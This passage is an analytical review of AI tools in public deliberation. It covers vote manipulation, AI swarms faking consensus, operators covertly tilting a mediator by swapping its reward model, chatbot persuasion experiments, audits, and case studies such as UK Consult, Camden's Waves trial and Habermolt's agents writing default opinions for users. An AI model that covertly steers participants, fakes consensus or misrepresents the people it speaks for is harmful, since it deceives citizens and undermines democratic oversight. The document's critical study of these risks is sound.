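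The earlier example of nine residents shows how this can happen under the Schulze method. Four ranked the statements A, B, C, three ranked them B, C, A, and two ranked them C, A, B. A won, although the three who ranked B first had ranked A last. If those three had pretended to prefer C to B, C would have beaten both A and B by five to four, and they would have got their second choice instead of their last. To do this deliberately, though, they would have had to know roughly how the others were going to vote, which is difficult when everyone ranks the statements in private.

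People can also exaggerate in the Habermas Machine before any vote, because the model drafts its statements from their written opinions. In the earlier example, the majority's opinions averaged 10 on a scale of support, the minority's averaged 0, and the initial statement was at 7.1. If the minority writes as if its position were −10, and its weight stays the same, the statement moves to 4.2. The majority can vote against such a statement, but only if the candidates include a better one.

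Tessler and colleagues say that fair use of the machine requires participants who are representative and contribute in good faith. Their participants had little reason to act in bad faith, since no policy depended on the results. People whose road or hospital was at stake might behave differently, so the experiments are weak evidence of how much strategic exaggeration to expect.

### Fake participants

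Any voting rule fails if one person can vote many times. The Schulze method protects against near-identical statements, but not against one person casting many near-identical votes under different names. If someone adds 250 invented residents to an online consultation with 750 real ones, that person controls a quarter of the votes, and the invented residents' opinions also influence what the model drafts.

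Language models make invented people more convincing. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, describe "swarms" of AI agents that keep persistent identities, pursue a common goal, adapt to people's responses and need little human supervision. Older networks of fake accounts were easier to detect because they posted similar text at similar times, whereas agents in a swarm could vary their opinions, slang and timing. Schroeder and colleagues are particularly worried about fabricated consensus, in which apparently independent people from different communities all seem to agree.

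That would be a serious problem for bridging systems, which treat agreement between people who usually disagree as a sign of quality. A swarm that posed as both sides could fake that agreement. In the earlier example of a camp of 90 raters and a camp of ten, approval from three of the ten was enough to publish a partisan note, so a few fake members of a small camp could have a large effect. Nudo and colleagues report that X requires raters to have an account at least six months old, a verified phone number and no recent violations of its rules. These checks make fake raters slower and more expensive to create, but do not prove that each account belongs to a different person.

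Schroeder and colleagues wrote a policy paper rather than running an experiment, and they separate documented trends from projections. They cite evidence that Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and that 1% of users saw 70% of its content. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that influence operations now use AI to hold text conversations with members of the public. But *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, describes the capabilities of full AI swarms as still emerging in October 2026. In its assessment, the most plausible near-term threat is a mixture of AI and human work, with people supplying the local knowledge and credibility.

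A campaign can also influence an AI fact-checker without joining the system. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. The network appears to be aimed mainly at the programs that collect training data for language models. An AI note writer that searches the web could find the same articles, so the number of websites that repeat a claim is a poor guide to whether it is true.

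Identity checks are one of the more promising defences, but they have drawbacks. Millions of people online have no identity documents, biometric checks create privacy risks, and criminals can take over verified accounts. Dissidents and whistleblowers may need to stay anonymous. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that platforms could verify people once and let them post anonymously, recheck them periodically, or charge a small fee. The fee would deter someone with 10,000 fake accounts, though it might also discourage some poorer participants.

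A citizens' assembly has a simpler defence, because the organizers choose whom to invite. A campaign cannot sign up 200 invented residents if the council selects 100 names from a register and meets the people in person. Opening the discussion to everyone removes that protection. AI mediation could ease Fishkin's trilemma by letting many more people take part, but the organizers would have to work much harder to ensure that each participant was real and took part only once. Even then, a real resident could ask a chatbot to write her opinion.

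### An operator who tilts the statements

Whoever runs an AI mediator can choose the question, the model and the instructions, and may be able to change the drafts. Tessler and colleagues tested for one kind of slant in their virtual citizens' assembly. For each group and question, they calculated the fraction of the machine's statements that fell on the "agree" side of the group's median opinion. Then they checked whether groups that saw more such statements also had more members who moved towards agreement.

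The researchers found no statistically significant link (b = 0.11, p = 0.15). The estimate was positive, with a standard error of 0.07 and a 95% confidence interval from slightly below zero to about 0.25, so the test does not rule out a modest effect. The result supports their view that accidental slant did not cause the shifts in opinion on subjects such as prisons and asylum, but does not prove it.

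The result is much less informative about deliberate tilting, because the researchers studied only slant that arose without anyone instructing the machine to favour a side. An operator with an agenda could produce far more. The measure also records only how far a statement is for or against a position. If a council wanted to close the high street, its mediator could always mention air quality but leave out deliveries and disabled access, and the statements could still fall near the middle of the scale.

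Participants' votes limit this somewhat. A group will probably reject a statement that badly misrepresents it, so a dishonest operator would have to choose the statement that best served their aims and that people would still accept. But voting cannot remove a slant that all the candidate statements share. Even small influences may matter. In the charity experiment by Parisi and colleagues, AI facilitators with no instructions to favour anyone changed one charity's share by about four to six percentage points.

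### How persuasive chatbots can be

No published experiment seems to have tested a mediator that secretly favours one side, so the closest evidence comes from chatbots that researchers told to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants spent an average of nine minutes discussing one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. They rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

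The average effect was 9.4 points. The combination of model, instructions and training that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive had an effect of 15.9 points, and 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of its effect remained.

A group statement is more like a short message than a conversation. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, which implies that the messages alone moved people by about seven points. A slanted group statement could have a smaller effect because it has to accommodate other views, or a larger one if people trust it more because it is presented as their own group's view.

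Telling the models to focus on facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than telling them only to persuade. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. The researchers also trained a reward model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about six points to nine, roughly the same as a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

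An operator could do something similar with the Habermas Machine by replacing its reward model with one that also rewards movement towards a preferred policy. Participants would see the same screens and go through the same vote. This would not require an especially large or expensive model.

Persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. Across all the experiments, 81% of the models' factual claims were accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive conditions, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive, since telling a model to fabricate information did not increase its persuasiveness. More probably, models that made many claims also made more mistakes. Still, an operator who optimized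 a mediator for persuasion could unintentionally misinform participants.

Newer models may be more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found that AI was more persuasive than ordinary people, the best performers in a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. A council therefore could not rely on a skilled human advocate to cancel out a biased AI.

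But the effects in these experiments are probably larger than they would be in ordinary life. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to have the conversations, and doubt that many would choose to spend so long discussing politics with a chatbot. This doubt applies less to a public consultation, where people have already set aside time and agreed to read what the AI writes.

### Open code, published data and outside audits

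X's openness is a safeguard, because Truong, Nudo and their colleagues could test the algorithm without asking permission. Researchers can also check its results. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, a study of Collaborative Notes, recalculated note scores from the entire history of ratings, which took less than a day because it ran only the first phase of the algorithm. Outsiders cannot do the same for Meta's and TikTok's versions.

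Publishing the code also helps attackers, who can test their methods on a copy. But they could learn a good deal about a secret system by trial and error, while honest researchers would be unable to warn the public about its faults. X hides raters' identities in its data, which protects volunteers but means that only X can check whether several accounts belong to one person. Nudo and colleagues also point out that the public code may not reproduce every rule and delay in the live system.

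The vote is the easiest part of an AI mediator to check, because anyone can recalculate the winner if the operator publishes the statements and the anonymized rankings. An auditor could not detect slanted drafting from a recount alone, and would also need the original opinions, every candidate statement, the predicted rankings, the instructions to the model and the exact model version.

The auditor could then run tests that no participant could. They could reverse the opinions, so that three residents oppose closing the high street and two support it, and see whether the statement changes to match. They could also give the same opinions to several different models and look for objections that only the official mediator leaves out. In their 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues call for continuous monitoring with interpretability tools, which examine how a model produces its output. This could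 help detect a change that someone makes after an audit.

Who appoints the auditor also matters. Schroeder and colleagues want independent oversight of defences against AI swarms, and warn that governments could enforce badly designed rules selectively against platforms they dislike. The conflict of interest is equally clear when a ministry consults citizens about a policy it has already announced, because it would run the mediator while hoping for a particular answer. Someone outside the ministry should therefore choose the auditor and publish the findings.

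## Surveys and case reports: public acceptance and use by institutions

Even a secure, well-audited tool achieves little if people refuse to use it or institutions ignore the results. Surveys suggest that many people are reluctant to join a deliberation run by AI, although those who try such tools often rate them well. Government records show that AI can sort public comments quickly and cheaply, but the records contain hardly any evidence that this leads to better decisions.

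### Willingness to take part

*Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports the best evidence of reluctance, a preregistered experiment with 1,850 adults in Germany who matched the population in age, gender, region and education. In February 2025, each participant read descriptions of six tasks from a list of 12, such as summarizing contributions, checking facts and translating. The researchers randomly attributed three of the six to AI and three to people. After each description, participants said how interested they would be in taking part and answered five questions about quality, such as whether they trusted the process and whether it would make it hard for people like them to be heard.

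Interest was 0.30 points lower when AI did the task, on a scale where the average answer was 3.95, and the quality rating was 0.29 points lower. These effects are small relative to the variation in people's answers (about 0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations), but the estimates are precise. Everyone judged both AI and human versions, which may have made them notice the contrast more than someone who receives a single invitation would.

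People who thought AI posed serious risks to society were the most put off. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's estimates imply that interest fell by about 0.47 points among people one standard deviation above the average in perceived risk, and by 0.13 among those one standard deviation below. People who saw few benefits in AI, or who doubted that it could ever have a personality or a sense of humour, were also more reluctant.

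Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this a new deliberative divide because it does not follow familiar inequalities such as those in education. A panel could match the population in age, income and schooling but still include too few people who distrust AI, which would be a particular problem if its subject were technology.

Respondents most disliked the use of AI for several of the tasks that researchers consider most promising, such as summarizing contributions, structuring arguments and combining opinions, all of which an AI mediator does. They minded AI fact-checking much less, although language models still make factual errors.

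Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, points out that the German study did not test any actual AI output. People might be less wary once they had read a good group statement. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch agree, but reply that most people deciding whether to accept an invitation will not have read such a statement either.

Acceptance also seems to depend on the AI's role. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of attitude surveys, describes an earlier German experiment by Starke and Lünich on decisions in public administration. Participants considered AI less legitimate than human decision-makers, but more legitimate when it supported a human decision than when it replaced one. They consistently rejected decisions made by AI alone.

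Approval in a survey may not lead to support in practice. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which more than 60% of respondents said they would approve of giving AI a quarter of the weight in decisions and politicians the rest. But in the 2022 election in Tama, a Tokyo suburb of 150,000 people, an "AI mayor" received only 516 votes, fewer than in an earlier attempt. The two results are only loosely comparable, because the candidate proposed giving AI much more than a quarter of the weight, and voters may have had other reasons to prefer its opponents.

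### Ratings after use

People who have used a tool are usually more positive. In the Habermas Machine experiments, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. But people who dislike the idea of AI in politics may never sign up, and those who find a tool frustrating may leave before rating it, so user ratings cannot show how the public as a whole would react.

In *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government*, Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues (2026) describe VoicesView, a tool they built to find and summarize comments residents have made at city council meetings. Every statement in the summary links to the comment behind it, including the video. They tried the tool with 72 residents of Ann Arbor and Seattle and measured their attitudes before and after use.

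After using the tool, 62% of participants agreed that the people who comment at meetings speak up for issues they care about, up from 49% before. The share who correctly answered a question about how council meetings work rose from 53% to 74%. Ten participants raised concerns about such tools, including political framing and the loss of human contact.

The share of participants who felt that local government heard their own voice also rose, from 28% to 46%. But they had only read and watched other people's comments, so the councils were no more responsive than before. Some participants may have been reasonably reassured to find that others were already making their case. An institution could nevertheless use a tool like this to make people feel heard without listening to them any more than before.

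Distrust of AI may be a smaller obstacle than distrust of the institution using it. *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, an OECD paper, cites the organisation's 2023 survey of member countries, in which fewer than one in three people thought their government would adopt an opinion expressed in a public consultation. That share had fallen since 2021.

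### How much authority a process has

The Democracy Levels framework has six levels, based on how much power the usual decision-maker has handed over. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) presents it for decisions about AI by companies and regulators, but its definitions apply just as well to a council's decisions about a high street. A council can say it is "giving residents a say" whether it intends to follow the result or ignore it, and the framework makes such claims more precise.

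| Level | What the public process does | Example for the high street |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The council decides alone |
| L1 | Informs the decision | The council asks residents for advice and interprets it as it likes |
| L2 | Produces a decision that takes effect unless vetoed under rules set in advance | A residents' panel writes the traffic order, which the council may veto on stated grounds |
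| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The council must carry out the panel's order if it is lawful and feasible |
| L4 | Starts automatically and is binding | Any proposal to close a main road triggers a binding panel |
| L5 | Also decides when and how such processes happen | Residents' bodies control the rules for calling and running panels |

A higher level is not always better, because a council that bound itself to a badly run panel could be stuck with a poor decision. Ovadya and colleagues also list qualities a process needs before anyone should give it more power. For instance, its participants should be representative and well informed, it should withstand manipulation, and outsiders should be able to follow how it reached its result. The institution must be able to commit to the outcome, and the public must know about the process and accept it.

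The framework's levels depend on how much authority a process has, regardless of its size or technology. A consultation with 50,000 participants and sophisticated AI analysis is still at L1 if a minister can disregard it, while a panel of 20 people with no technology would be at L3 if its decision were binding. Community Notes is nearer to L3 than most public consultations are, because contributors' ratings determine which notes X displays. But its contributors are not a representative sample, and X controls the rules.

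### Fifty uses in 22 countries

The OECD's chapter in a joint report with the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, reviews 50 uses of AI in public participation in 22 countries and sorts the tools into nine types. The most common were tools that group and summarize comments, chatbots that answer questions, and automatic translation. AI facilitation was less common, although most of the experiments have tested it.

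The researchers found the cases through desk research, and the OECD warns that the findings do not generalize to all uses of AI in participation. The review is better as a catalogue than as an evaluation. It also contains at least one error, giving the total number of participants in all the Habermas Machine experiments as the size of the virtual assembly.

Four of its cases illustrate the range:

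| Case | What the AI did | What the OECD reports |
|---|---|---|
| Chile, 2021: pensions and healthcare | Shared out speaking time and encouraged people to join in | 514 people deliberated online for three days |
| Cambridge, UK, 2024: neighbourhood design | Analysed comments and generated a report | Staff estimated that it halved their analysis time |
| Finland, 2024: various policy issues | Mapped agreement and disagreement among voters on Polis | More than 18,000 people took part |
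| Deschutes County, Oregon, 2024: youth homelessness | Transcribed and analysed an assembly's discussions | 30 residents made 23 recommendations, each with over 77% approval |

The largest of the four was "What do you think, Finland?", a consultation run by Sitra, a Finnish innovation body. Participants could add their own statements, but voting began with an initial set, so whoever chose that set influenced what people discussed. Sitra says it aims to make participation a regular part of policymaking, but the OECD does not report any policy that the consultation changed.

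In Cambridge, the council had already drafted five design principles from an earlier round of comments and was asking residents for their views on these. The time saving is the staff's estimate, and it does not show whether they understood the comments better than they would have by reading them all, or whether the final design code was better. The effect on outcomes is also unclear in the Chilean Senate and Deschutes County cases, because the OECD describes the discussions and recommendations but no resulting decision.

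The OECD thinks that AI can make participation cheaper, larger and more accessible, but that no technology can repair a weak connection between participation and decisions. The strength of that connection depends on political will and on whether officials have to respond. In a broader survey of AI and democracy, the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, described the field as "diverse, fragmented, and boutique". It saw promise in many individual projects, but wrote that AI appeared so far to have done little to renew democracy.

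### Sorting consultation responses in the UK

The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year. According to the OECD, a consultation with 30,000 responses typically takes 25 analysts three months. The government's AI team built a tool called Consult to speed this up. It finds recurring themes in the written responses, sorts the responses by theme and displays the results on a dashboard. Officials check the themes and still have to analyse the material and write the government's reply.

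Consult's best-known use was for an independent review of the water industry, which received more than 50,000 responses. Horton (2025) reports that Consult grouped them into themes in about two hours for £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. The work would otherwise have taken weeks.

Reviewing 50,000 responses in 22 hours would allow about 1.6 seconds for each. The Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation* gives a median review time of 23 seconds in an earlier trial, on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. At that speed, 50,000 responses would take nearly 320 hours. Unless many experts each spent 22 hours, they must have checked only the themes and perhaps a sample of responses, so the AI sorted most responses without anyone confirming that it had done so correctly.

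The Scottish trial found that Consult's errors made little difference to the ranking of themes. Consult scored 0.76 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of its assigned themes that were right with the share of the right themes it found. The OECD adds that the tool had trouble identifying themes missing from its initial list, and that analysts wanted more control over some steps. A missing theme may not affect the ranking, but a rare objection, such as the one about reaching a dialysis clinic, could still matter to a minister.

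Public Sector Executive reports that Consult matched two groups of experts 83% of the time, while the groups matched each other only 55% of the time. This doesn't necessarily mean Consult was more accurate than the experts, because if a match with either group counted, it had two chances to be right whenever the groups disagreed. The experts' low agreement also shows that there is often no single correct way to sort a response. TechRadar's *Humphrey to the rescue* makes a similar point, and reports experts' concern that AI analysis may miss things a human reader would notice.

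How officials check a tool also affects how accurate it appears. The UK government evaluated CAT, another of its consultation tools, by letting reviewers amend the AI's analysis and then comparing the original with their final version. This method could overstate accuracy, because a busy reviewer may accept a doubtful label that they would not have chosen themselves. Having some reviewers sort the same responses without seeing the AI's answers would be safer.

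The UK government estimates in *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* that Consult could eventually save 75,000 days of manual work a year. The OECD reports 75,000 hours instead, with £20 million in savings. That would be about £267 an hour, which is implausibly high for this kind of work. The same amount per day would be reasonable, so the government's figure is probably right. Both figures are projections that assume every consultation uses the tool.

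The government also says that Consult helped speed up its decision to abolish Ofwat, which regulates water companies in England and Wales. It does not say that ministers would have decided differently without the tool, and it is too early to tell whether abolishing the regulator will improve the water industry. The consultation was at L1 because ministers were free to ignore the responses.

Faster sorting could still improve officials' judgement if they used the time saved well. Scotland's public health minister, Jenni Minto, said in a UK government press release that Consult had let her officials move sooner to the policy questions and the details of the evidence. This is plausible, but the evaluations measured the accuracy and speed of the sorting, not the quality of the advice officials then wrote.

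### Camden's Waves trial

In September 2025, the London borough of Camden launched a conversation about adult social care, which includes help for older and disabled people. It was the first trial of Waves, a model that alternates between open online participation and deliberation by a small panel. The think tank Demos led the programme with funding from Google.org. Camden has published a record of what worked and what did not.

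When it launched the trial, Camden Council (2025) said it would use "the power of AI" to let thousands of residents shape decisions. According to *Who Cares?* (Camden Council, 2026), its report on the trial, more than 1,500 took part. Over 1,200 of them answered an opening question about what would matter most if they or someone they loved needed care. A randomly selected panel of 50 was then invited to deliberate online, and 41 attended. In the third phase, more than 550 residents commented on the panel's early ideas, and 30 panel members returned for the final phase.

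AI contributed much less than the launch had suggested:

- **Remesh**, the survey platform, showed people a selection of others' answers and predicted how they would vote on the rest. Camden did not use the predictions or the analysis of consensus because of technical questions that the provider had not resolved.
- **PSi**, an audio discussion platform, was meant to let small groups manage without facilitators. Staff still had to help, and they had to check its AI analysis by hand.
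- **KnowMore**, a chatbot that answered questions from a fixed set of trusted documents, attracted very little use.

The panel held its final sessions on Zoom, with human facilitators and no special deliberation software.

PSi's difficulties also affected the results. The platform spread the panel's 71 ideas for improving social care over short discussions and eliminated the least popular after each round. Some participants never discussed some of the ideas. Camden concluded that the ranking was premature and lacked rigour. If the council had promised in advance to fund the top-ranked ideas, it would have been bound by a vote that its own staff did not trust.

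Self-managed groups had mixed results. In Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, one of the organizers reports that between 83% and 93% of participants felt they had opportunities to share their ideas. But some groups sat in silence at first, and quieter members said little. Demos had not decided whether such groups needed a human facilitator.

Participants rated the process highly. In the third phase, 78% of those who answered the evaluation gave Remesh four or five stars out of five. However, only 564 of the 1,123 people who started that survey finished it, so the rating leaves out most of those who gave up. Among the panel members who stayed to the end, 93% thought the outcome fairly reflected their discussions.

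That outcome was a set of expectations for individuals, communities, care workers, the council and central government. The panel had set the threshold for consensus at 73% support, and each of the five groups of expectations received between 83% and 97%. Some of the headings, such as "Act Respectfully & With Kindness" and "Fair & Sustainable Funding", would be hard to oppose. But the panel also gave a reason for each expectation and described how people would know it had been met, which makes the expectations more useful than they appear from the headings alone.

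On July 6, 2026, Camden's cabinet formally noted the findings, supported a plan to promote them nationally, and recommended social care as a topic for a council debate, according to the resolution published in the Open Government Network's *We Care* (2026). The accompanying report, Camden Council's *We Care* (2026), states that it did not seek a formal decision, so the process was at L1.

The exercise may still influence policy. Camden plans to use the findings in its next social care strategy, due for approval in 2027, and to send them to a national commission on social care. It has also promised to tell participants what it did with their ideas. The most specific lesson so far is that residents did not know the council was already doing most of what the panel suggested. In response, Camden plans to provide clearer and earlier information about care and its costs, starting in summer 2026.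 This is reasonable evidence that the exercise affected the council's plans, but it does not show that AI was responsible or that residents have found care easier to arrange.

Camden attributes much of the turnout to outreach. It advertised on bus shelters, worked with community groups, offered a £1,000 prize draw and paid panel members the London Living Wage. It now prefers in-person or mixed formats to fully online ones, and wants future tools to be open-source and customizable where possible. The Bertelsmann Stiftung (2026) similarly lists dependence on closed, proprietary systems among the risks of using AI in participation. Camden's decision to set aside Remesh's predictions shows one practical drawback of that dependence.

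### AI representatives

Even when an AI writes the summaries, people still have to find time to take part. The Habermolt platform reduces this burden by giving each user an AI agent that deliberates for them. According to Low and colleagues, the agent interviews its user and stores what it learns in a text file. It then regularly checks for new discussions, joins those it judges it has enough information to join, writes an opinion for its user and ranks the proposed group statements. Users can correct anything the agent has written.

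By May 2026, the platform's 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations. That is about 15 per agent, more than most people would write themselves. With an agent, a resident who works two jobs could put a view on record in every local consultation without attending any of them.

The opinions may not be the resident's own, though. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each deliberation were, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Those that agents wrote without consulting their users averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 agents began with the same four words. Agents with longer files on their users did not write more distinctive opinions. The researchers suspect that the language model generated a default opinion when it lacked the user's. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews,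 and the people interviewed may have differed from other users, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Users are supposed to catch such mistakes, but only eight of the 91 people whose opinions came from agents hosted by the platform revised an opinion. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked. Correcting an agent changes its future contributions but not those it has already made in similar discussions. An agent that misrepresented its user's view of road closures could have repeated the error in a dozen discussions before anyone noticed.

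Low and colleagues also found that statements the agents judged representative of their users tended to be too general to act on. They compared ten ways of producing a statement in ten deliberations, with two language models as judges. The platform's own election produced the most representative statements, but these scored only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could put them into practice. A model given all the opinions and told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9.

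How much a statement loses by being specific depends heavily on the judge. Agents in effect compared each statement with a plain summary and chose which better represented their user. The specific statement won only 26% of these comparisons with one judge but 87% with the other, close to the 93% for the platform's election. The trade-off may therefore be much milder than the first judge's scores suggest. No human users rated the statements in this test.

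The largest loss is that users do not deliberate. They don't hear an opponent's reasons or reconsider their own, except perhaps when they read the final statement. They may therefore miss the kind of change reported by Camden's panel, where 83% of members said that their view of their own role in social care had changed a lot. An AI representative can give a council its user's current views, but not the views that person would hold after three evenings with experts and neighbours. Low and colleagues do not report any institution acting on Habermolt's results.

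### Forecasting in government

The 2021 agenda called for AI forecasting, not consultation tools. The OECD reports that governments already use AI to make predictions, explore future scenarios and compare policy options, but it gives no accuracy figures and no examples from the kinds of military or diplomatic crises the agenda was meant to address. Widespread use would not show that the forecasts are accurate. Officials could test this with the Brier score, a standard measure that squares the difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Lower average scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, while a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. A government that recorded its AI forecasts in advance and compared their scores with those of its own analysts on the same questions could learn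 which to trust. It would also need to record whether ministers saw the forecasts and what they did differently as a result.
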